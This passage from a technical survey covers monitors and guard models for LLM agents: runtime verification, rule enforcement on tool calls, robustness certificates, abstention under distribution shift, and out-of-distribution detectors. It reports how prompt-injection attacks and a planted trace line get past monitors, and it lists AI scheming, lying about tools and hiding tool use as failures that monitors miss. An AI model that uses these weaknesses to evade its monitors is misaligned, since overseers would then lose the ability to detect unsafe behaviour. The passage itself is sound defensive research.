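Judging one rule at a time helped most with exceptions and conditions, but in that test the researchers had already assembled the context relevant to each rule, which is part of the work of combining them. Judging rules separately also requires a call to the model for each one. Exact agreement is a stricter standard than many monitors need. The conversations broke between 5.5 and 6.8 rules on average, so a monitor could miss several and still correctly flag the conversation. Because the conversations broke so many rules, the benchmark also gives little evidence about false alarms on conversations that break none.

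A correct verdict also does not prove that the monitor used the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B then answered "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model fine-tuned to follow written policies, did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, though the order did not affect the correct verdict. For many inputs, DynaGuard-8B probably relied more on what it had learned policies usually forbid than on the policy it received.

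Checking simple rules for web agents transfers better. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of about 60,000 pairs of a trace and a rule, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. They trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters on four of five kinds of website and tested it on the fifth. Average accuracy was 90.8% on the unfamiliar kind and 93.3% on the familiar ones. People who relabelled a sample of the pairs agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time, so small differences at this level mean little. Existing safety models did not transfer to the task. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing, and Llama Guard 3 flagged almost everything.

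The websites came from a single test environment and each pair involved one rule, so the result does not show that the guard model could combine rules or handle a different type of policy. When Pham and colleagues added PolicyGuardBench's training rules to their own guard model's data, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed on two others. Most of the remaining errors by Wen and colleagues' guard model were missed violations, many of them involving cumulative limits, such as a shopping budget that the purchases exceed only in total.

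## Formal guarantees for verdicts on agent behaviour

For some rules, a short program can give the correct verdict on every possible trace of an agent's behaviour, whereas a language model can misapply a written policy. The developer has to write the rule in a formal language and record the trace as a sequence of events. The study of such programs is called runtime verification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) explains that they check a system's behaviour as the system runs, and can do so without a model of the system.

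### One rule as an automaton

Take the rule "no data access before authentication". Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Only two are needed here: $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\mathbf{O}$ means "at this step or an earlier one". Let *access* be true at steps where the agent reads customer data, and *auth* at steps where a login succeeds. The rule is then

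$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{access} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\textit{auth})$$

A monitor for this rule can be an automaton with two states. It starts in the locked state.

| State | Login succeeds | Agent reads data | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Move to unlocked | Raise an alarm | No change |
| Unlocked | No change | No change | No change |

Here it is at work on a short trace:

| Step | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
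|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks about an order | Locked | Acceptable |
| 2 | Agent reads the order | Locked | Violation |
| 3 | Login fails | Locked | Acceptable |
| 4 | Login succeeds | Unlocked | Acceptable |
| 5 | Agent reads the order | Unlocked | Acceptable |

Steps 2 and 5 contain the same tool call but need different verdicts, so a monitor that judged each call on its own would get one of them wrong.

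The automaton gets both right because it is unlocked exactly when a login has already succeeded. That is true at the start, and every entry in the first table keeps it true. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at exactly those steps where the agent reads data without an earlier login. Its verdicts are exact for traces of any length, and it needs only one bit of memory. Distribution shift cannot make the verdicts wrong either, because the monitor did not learn the rule from examples.

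Many other rules have such monitors. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that a monitoring program returns "true" exactly when a history of events satisfies a rule. The proof covers every rule in the paper's rule language, every history and every meaning of the basic propositions. Rules in this language can also limit how long ago an earlier event may have happened.

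A monitor can run in constant memory only if its set of propositions is fixed. If an agent serves many customers and each must log in before the agent reads their data, the monitor has to store which customers have logged in. Its memory use then grows with the number of customers, though not with the number of events.

### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The authentication rule is a safety property, meaning a finite part of the trace is enough to prove any violation. *PrefixGuard* (2026) notes that, in a version of this logic for finite traces, every safety property has an automaton that enters a permanent "bad" state exactly when a violation has occurred. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, so every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits these definitions to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider,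 who also proved that every property of traces combines a safety property and a liveness property.

Suppose an agent runs indefinitely and must never stop reporting to its supervisor, meaning that every step is eventually followed by a report. A finite trace cannot prove that the agent follows this rule, because the agent may never report again, and cannot refute it, because the agent may still report later. A monitor that can return "true", "false" or "unknown" must therefore always return "unknown".

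A property is monitorable if a definite verdict always remains possible, whatever has happened so far. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) shows that all safety properties are monitorable, but that a liveness property is not if no finite trace can confirm it. Sometimes whether a verdict is possible depends on the trace. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the example "$p$ holds at the second step, or $p$ holds infinitely often", which is satisfied once $p$ holds at the second step, but which no finite trace can settle if $p$ does not hold then.

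Developers can usually avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "Report at least once every 100 steps" is a safety property, and a monitor can check it with a counter. If a session ends, developers can also treat any obligation still unmet as a violation.

### Missing events and wrong labels

A monitor's guarantee covers only the events the monitor receives. Ferrando (2026) proved in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a monitor can give exact verdicts if and only if traces that look the same to it always need the same verdict. If the record leaves out which customer logged in, for example, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent read that customer's order or someone else's.

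Preventing violations takes more than detecting them. In Ferrando's proof, prevention requires every action with an effect to pass through the monitor, which must check actions one at a time against what has actually happened. The monitor must also reject every violation, and a rejection must stop the action. A tool that bypasses the monitor breaks the first condition. Checking two purchases at the same moment breaks the one-at-a-time condition, because each can fit within the budget even if their total exceeds it.

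The events also have to be translated into propositions such as *auth*. For tool calls, a program can often do this by looking up the tool's name and result. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) points out that recognising whether a model has greeted someone warmly, for example, is harder and may require the conversation's history. If a learned model does the translation, it reintroduces errors, which may persist in the automaton's state. Suppose a model judges from the chat whether a customer has proved their identity, and has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor has wrongly unlocked by step 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Once unlocked, it stays unlocked. *LEANGUARD*'s theorem still holds, because it applies to any meaning of the propositions, including a wrong one.

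The written rule can also be wrong, and a monitor would apply a mistranslated rule as exactly as a correct one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

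*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before the agent makes it. Its authentication rule requires the logged-in customer to own the order, which Agent-C checks in the shop's database. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. An automatic solver then looks for a continuation that satisfies every rule. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another, up to a limit. Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after adding a call that passes this check.

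Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. The table gives results for the 115 retail tasks. AgentSpec, an earlier system, also enforces formal rules, whereas the guard model DynaGuard reads the policy in English.

| Agent | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
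| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Agents with Agent-C also followed the policy in all 50 airline tasks and in another 34 tasks where the user tried to get the agent to break it. In the retail half of those 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time.

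The theorem predicts the 100% scores, since Agent-C enforced the same policy that the tests measured. The scores are good evidence that the program works as intended, but they do not show that the policy covers every harmful action. The higher completion rates are more informative because no theorem implies them. They probably come from having the model try again instead of only refusing. On the airline tasks, though, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

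Blocking unsafe actions can be much less effective. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on τ-bench in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents found other unsafe routes.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formal rules from the English retail policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, compliance and task completion were the same as with handwritten rules. This is much better than the benchmark of planning translations would suggest, but the result comes from a single policy.

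### Replaying rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well general rules work on traces published by other researchers. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something or transferring money. They then ran MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, on two collections of traces. AgentDojo contains runs without an attack and runs in which an attacker hid instructions in the material an agent read. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless until the last call.

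The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%) and 347 of 483 chains in STAC (71.8%). They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). Two other monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 chains in STAC, so a faulty monitor probably did not cause the errors.

The main problem was that the traces lacked the information the rules were meant to check. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, as a keyword list would have. This is a limitation of the collections, not of agent traces in general. In 52.5% of 1,980 traces from τ-bench, where the policy requires confirmation, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data.

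Rules that used information in the trace did better. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, flagging only transfers to payees who did not appear in earlier account records reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker can sometimes write to the trace. When the researchers planted one line that made the payee look familiar, the monitor cleared 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent had returned the name. With this rule, the planted line no longer caused the monitor to clear any runs, and detection and false alarms stayed the same.

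### Rules for known attack patterns

Developers can also derive rules from past attacks. In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) derived eight rules from 847 attack traces of GPT-4o-mini and tested them on eight language models. Recall ranged from 75% for a DeepSeek model to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang explains the differences with a bound. Suppose attacks follow distinct patterns with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and each rule catches exactly one pattern. Then $n$ rules can do no better than catch the $n$ most common patterns, so

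$$\text{recall} \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

If attacks are spread evenly over 100 patterns, eight rules catch at most 8% of them.

The bound does not apply to a single rule that catches many patterns. For example, the authentication rule catches every sequence of calls that reaches customer data without a login, including sequences no attacker has tried. A rule about what must come before an action therefore generalises better than a list of known attacks.

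The measurements are weak evidence for the bound. Zhang estimated the pattern probabilities only from attacks the monitor missed, but compared the bound with recall on all attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported bound is 27%, although the eight largest groups in the published list contain 55 of the 135 missed attacks, or 41%.

Zhang also proposes predicting recall from entropy, a measure of how widely attacks are spread over patterns. Entropy and recall had a strong negative correlation across the eight models ($r = -0.87$), but high entropy does not always mean low recall. For example, if one pattern accounts for 90% of attacks and a million others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.5 bits. Zhang's test predicts recall below 20% whenever entropy is above 2 bits, yet a single rule would catch 90% of these attacks.

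### Predicting violations before they happen

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, combine formal rules with a learned model so that a monitor can warn before a violation occurs. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their system, ProbGuard, reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on. From recorded traces, it then learns a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the agent was in state $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and moved from there to state $j$ in $n_{ij}$ of them, the estimated probability of that move is

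$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of possible next states. With 30 visits and four possible next states, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.

The chance of staying safe for $k$ more steps follows from the chances for $k-1$ steps:

$$p_k(i) = \sum_j \hat P(j \mid i)\, p_{k-1}(j)$$

Here $p_0$ is 1 for safe states, and $p_k$ is 0 for unsafe ones for every $k$. ProbGuard intervenes when the long-run value falls below a threshold.

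The researchers tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. When the monitor warned the agent and let it continue, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

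In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor with a threshold of 30% gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

ProbGuard also has a guarantee, but it is statistical and requires enough traces. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 traces each to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They used 30, so the guarantee does not cover the models they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the past that affects the future. The transition probabilities are learned, so they can become wrong if the agent or its environment changes.

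### Proving that a neural evaluator's verdict is constant

Many verdicts, such as whether a message is threatening, have no exact rule, so developers need a neural evaluator. They can still try to produce a robustness certificate, which is a proof that the evaluator's verdict is the same for every input in a defined set. The certificate does not show that the verdict is correct, but if the verdict is correct for one input in the set and the right answer is the same throughout, the verdict is correct for all of them.

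One method bounds the values each activation can take, layer by layer. Suppose activation $i$ lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, so its outputs have centres $Wc + b$ and lie within $|W|r$ of them, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Other layers have similar rules. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the threshold, every input in the set gets the same verdict.

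For a linear probe on a single activation vector, this calculation is exact. If every activation can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the score before squashing changes by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 1,000 weights of average absolute value 0.04, a score that is 2 above the threshold stays above it if $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.05.

In deeper networks, the ranges become too wide because the method ignores how activations depend on each other. If two activations both equal $x$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method calculates a range of −2 to 2. The problem is worse in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because attention multiplies activations together. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published an early method for transformers in 2020 and tested it on changes of one or two words in models with up to three layers. In 2021,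 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues extended such proofs to 12 layers, but many guard models have several dozen.

These methods work on inputs of a fixed length. Proving that a verdict never changes on inputs of any length requires showing that no input gets the opposite verdict. In 2025, Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange published a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether such an input exists for an idealised transformer with unlimited numerical precision. The problem becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed size, as on real computers, but some versions take exponential time in the worst case.

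### Certificates from random changes

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, because it only has to run them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the majority verdict. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the evaluator gives the majority verdict with a probability of $p$, then the majority verdict stays the same for every input within a distance of

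$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is 1.16. In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty. It also applies only to the majority verdict, which may require a thousand runs of the evaluator.

Nobody can add a small number to a word, but an evaluator can judge a random selection of an input's tokens. Suppose it keeps $k$ of $n$ tokens and hides the rest. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the chance that the selection includes at least one of them is

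$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If none of the replaced tokens is among those kept, the evaluator receives exactly what it would have received before. The probability of any verdict therefore changes by at most $\Delta$, the chance that at least one replaced token is kept. If the majority verdict had probability $p$ on the original text, it can't change as long as $p - \Delta$ is more than one half. With 200 tokens, 20 of them kept at random, and $p = 0.95$, this certifies the verdict against any five replacements but not against six. However, the evaluator has to reach its verdict from a tenth of the text.

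In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a simpler certificate for text added at the end of a prompt. A filter checks the whole prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags a harmful prompt on its own, the procedure also flags that prompt with any ending of up to $d$ tokens, because one of the checks removes that ending. The extra checks raise the false positive rate, which reaches 2.1% with $d = 20$ if each check has an independent rate of 0.1%.

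### Inputs that mean the same

Developers would most like to prove that an evaluator gives the same verdict on all inputs with the same meaning, but that set is hard to define. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" differ by one word, while a translation into French may change every word and keep the meaning. The certificate against five replacements therefore covers many edits that should change the verdict and leaves out most paraphrases.

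Lists of synonyms are closer to what is needed, and calculated ranges can cover more combinations than anyone could check one by one. If each of 20 words has four alternatives, there are $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion. But synonyms depend on context. "Hard" can replace "firm" in a sentence about a mattress and "difficult" in one about an exam, so a list that ignores context would allow "hard mattress" to become "difficult mattress". Such lists also leave out changes of word order, tone or language.

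Fact-checking software faces the same problem when it has to recognise a reworded version of a claim that has already been checked. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking. They found that such matching is routine but is done without a stated criterion for when two claims are equivalent. Almost all the techniques they found for verifying the checking systems themselves came from other fields.

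A developer could train a model to decide which inputs mean the same thing, but the certificate would then depend on that model being right about inputs nobody has checked.

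## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

If an evaluator must give a verdict on every input, nobody can guarantee low error on an arbitrary deployment distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that such a guarantee requires either making assumptions about the inputs or letting the evaluator abstain on some of them. A useful guarantee must also limit abstention, and the difficulty is deciding which inputs that limit should apply to.

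### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, limit abstention on the training distribution and errors on the deployment distribution. In their framework, PQ learning, the learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns an evaluator $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on all others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these must hold:

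$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f^*(x)\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[x \notin S\big] \le \varepsilon$$

$P$ and $Q$ can be any two distributions, but the correct verdict on each input must be the same under both, and the class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate evaluators must contain the correct rule $f^*$.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled inputs, and let $S$ contain every possible input.
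2. Search $\mathcal{H}$ for the candidate $c$ with the highest score. The score is the share of the deployment sample that lies in $S$ and on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, minus $n+1$ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
3. If the highest score is at most $\varepsilon$, stop and return $h$ and $S$.
4. Otherwise, remove from $S$ every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and go back to step 2.

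For the pharmacy's guard model, suppose the training labels are "acceptable" up to 30 mg and "unsafe" from 50 mg, and $h$ flags doses from 50 mg. If 20% of deployment requests are for 31 to 49 mg and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, Rejectron finds a candidate that flags everything from 31 mg. That candidate fits the training labels as well as $h$ does, so Rejectron abstains on doses from 31 to 49 mg. In the next round, no candidate that fits the labels disagrees with $h$ on the remaining doses, so the algorithm stops. If only 1% of deployment requests had been in that range, it would have stopped immediately without abstaining on any request, and the error rate on the sample would have been at most 1%.

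The proof that errors are rare relies on $f^*$ being one of the candidates. If $h$ were wrong on inputs in $S$ that made up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment sample, $f^*$ would score above $\varepsilon$, because it agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also rarely abstains on inputs from $P$. A candidate that disagrees with $h$ on even one training input has a negative score, so Rejectron never removes a training input from $S$. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment sample from $S$, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, which keeps $S$ simple enough to generalise to new inputs from $P$.

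If $\mathcal{H}$ has VC dimension $v$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ and the abstention rate on $P$ at most $\varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For a linear probe on 1,000 activations, reaching an $\varepsilon$ of 1% takes about 1.8 billion inputs from each distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no algorithm can shrink the sum of the two rates faster than $\sqrt{v/n}$. Halving the sum therefore takes four times as many labels, whereas about twice as many would be enough without distribution shift.

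A version of the guarantee covers an attacker who knows $h$ and chooses the deployment inputs. If the attacker finds one mistake and sends that input thousands of times, it becomes a large share of the deployment sample, which leads Rejectron to abstain on it. But Rejectron needs the whole batch before it can choose $S$, so a monitor that has to answer at once can only apply the result after it has answered.

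The guarantee fails if $\mathcal{H}$ does not contain the correct rule. In the earlier toy example of odd and even word counts, the candidates that fit the training labels differ only on the longest deployment conversations. Rejectron would therefore abstain on almost none of the conversations and miss nearly all the unsafe ones.

### Why abstention in deployment has no fixed limit

A developer would prefer a limit on abstention under $Q$, since those are the inputs that arrive in use. No algorithm can promise one. If $P$ and $Q$ do not overlap, the training labels may give no information about any deployment input, and the only way to avoid errors is to abstain on nearly everything. The general bound is

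$$\Pr_Q[x \notin S] \le \Pr_P[x \notin S] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

so abstention can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions. Where the density ratio is at most $C$, abstention is at most $C$ times as common as in training. With the ratio of 40 from the example about long conversations, an abstention rate of 0.1% in training could become 4% in deployment.

The search in step 2 is also computationally intractable for many classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced it with the easier task of learning when noise affects only one of the two labels, and proved that PQ learning is at least as hard as this task. Even this task is probably intractable for rules as simple as "flag the input if all of these features are present". Assumptions about the training inputs help. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues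 (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of combined linear rules, at a fixed error rate, when the training inputs follow a normal distribution or certain similar ones.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole distribution

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), the learner accepts or rejects the deployment distribution as a whole. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability. If the learner accepts, its evaluator must have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on $Q$. If the inputs have the same distribution under $Q$ as under $P$, the learner must accept.

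One of their methods uses the disagreement region. The learner trains an evaluator $\hat f$ that is close to $f^*$ on $P$, and considers all the candidates that are equally close to $\hat f$. The disagreement region $D$ contains every input on which two of these candidates give different verdicts. Since $f^*$ is among them, $\hat f$ can be wrong only inside $D$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(\hat f) \le Q(D)$$

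The learner can estimate $Q(D)$ from unlabelled inputs. Suppose the pharmacy's training doses are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 mg, and the labels rule out every limit except those from 300 to 310 mg. The remaining candidates disagree on doses from 301 to 310 mg, or 1% of training inputs. If about 1% of deployment requests are in that range, the learner accepts the deployment distribution and certifies an error rate of about 1%. If 30% are, it rejects the distribution, whereas Rejectron would abstain only on those ten doses.

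This test works badly when unsafe inputs are very rare. Suppose inputs have $d$ normally distributed features and the correct rule flags only a region so remote that the training data contain no unsafe examples. The direction of this region cannot be determined from the labels, and the candidate rules that fit them disagree on about half of all ordinary inputs, so the test would reject even without any shift. For this case, Klivans and colleagues compare averages of products of features in the training and deployment samples. If these match closely enough, extreme inputs are rare in every direction in deployment too, and the answer "acceptable" is nearly always right.

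Neither method can detect a change in the correct verdicts. If every correct verdict were reversed in deployment while the inputs stayed the same, the learner would receive the same data as without a shift, so it would have to accept and would be wrong almost everywhere. When no candidate is perfect, the guarantee therefore includes $\lambda$, the lowest combined error rate under $P$ and $Q$, as does the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightened the other part of the bound. If the best candidate is wrong on 5% of inputs under both distributions, $\lambda$ is 10%, the standard guarantee is about 15%, and the new one is about 10%.

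A learner that rejects whole distributions may also reject too readily. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier algorithms could reject a deployment set after a tiny shift, and they give versions that accept when the total variation distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about $P$, any efficient algorithm for rejecting whole distributions yields an efficient algorithm for the seemingly harder task of rejecting individual inputs.

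### The extension to neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended testable learning from yes-or-no verdicts to numerical scores, which is the form a reward model's output takes. The test compares the features' covariance matrices in the two samples. For the linear reward model described earlier, with weight error $e$, the mean squared error is $e^\top\Sigma_P e$ in training and $e^\top\Sigma_Q e$ in deployment. If the test establishes that

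$$u^\top\Sigma_Q u \le 1.1\,u^\top\Sigma_P u \quad \text{for every vector } u$$

then the mean squared error can rise by at most 10%, whatever $e$ is. In the coding example, commands that delete files occurred in one training response in 10,000. If they occurred in one deployment response in 100, the corresponding entry of the matrix would be 100 times larger and the test would reject.

For neural networks, the algorithm constructs suitable features from both samples. The results require:

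- activation functions whose slope is bounded;
- training inputs that are either bounded, with a further condition on their tails, or have tails that fall faster than exponentially;
- labels that are not too extreme, in training and in deployment.

They assume nothing about the deployment inputs. For bounded training inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial. For deeper networks with general activation functions, it can grow exponentially with the width of the first layer, which makes the algorithm too slow for a network the size of a guard model. The algorithm also fits its own predictor, essentially a polynomial, so it does not certify a network that a developer has already trained.

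### Detectors that work on language models

Practical out-of-distribution detectors give up the guarantee and compute a score for how unusual each input is. One such score is perplexity. A language model trained on familiar conversations assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})\Big)$$

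If every token has a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. Because perplexity averages over tokens, it has the same weakness as an averaging probe. If ten tokens in 1,000 have a probability of 1/1,000 and the rest stay at 1/5, the perplexity rises only to 5.3.

The Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations. From familiar examples, the developer calculates the average activation vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this time after subtracting the mean. The distance of a new vector $x$ is

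$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Take two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point's is larger because its combination of coordinates is unusual, even though neither coordinate is unusual on its own.

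With an ensemble, a developer trains several evaluators on the same data and treats an input as unfamiliar if their verdicts differ. This fails when the evaluators all generalise in the same wrong way. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) instead trains classifiers to disagree. The method, a practical relative of Rejectron, rewards new classifiers for matching the training labels and, with a much smaller weight, for contradicting the original classifier on deployment inputs. If they contradict it more often on those inputs than on fresh inputs from $P$, the shift is probably harmful. On images and tabular data, the test could detect shifts from as few as ten deployment inputs, but it assesses the sample as a whole, not each input.

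### The MOOD benchmark

Such detectors are hard to test on published guard models, because the models' training data may already include any failure a researcher thinks of. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 labelled training conversations, with prompts from an Anthropic dataset and responses written by a language model at various levels of harmfulness. It tests monitors on seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out. A language-model judge checked samples of the training conversations for these failures. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of them, and most of those flags were mistaken.

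The researchers added a multiple of the detector's score to the guard model's. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no unfamiliar example influenced the choice. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
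|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
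| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in recall as 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy, and every monitor missed nearly all the insecure code and deception about tools. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than one (37.1%) because their scores were highly correlated.

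A Qwen2.5 monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter guard model with no detector (36.0%). Adding both detectors to the larger model raised its average to 43.5%, so size and detectors can each improve the score. But the detectors' benefit was inconsistent, and together they added only 0.4 points for Gemma 2 27B.

More varied training data helped with some failures. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on the other six kinds of failure as well, it caught 70% of scheming cases, while separate models each trained on one of the six caught 36% between them. The model trained on the combined data did no better than the separate ones on jailbreaks and sycophancy.

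### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

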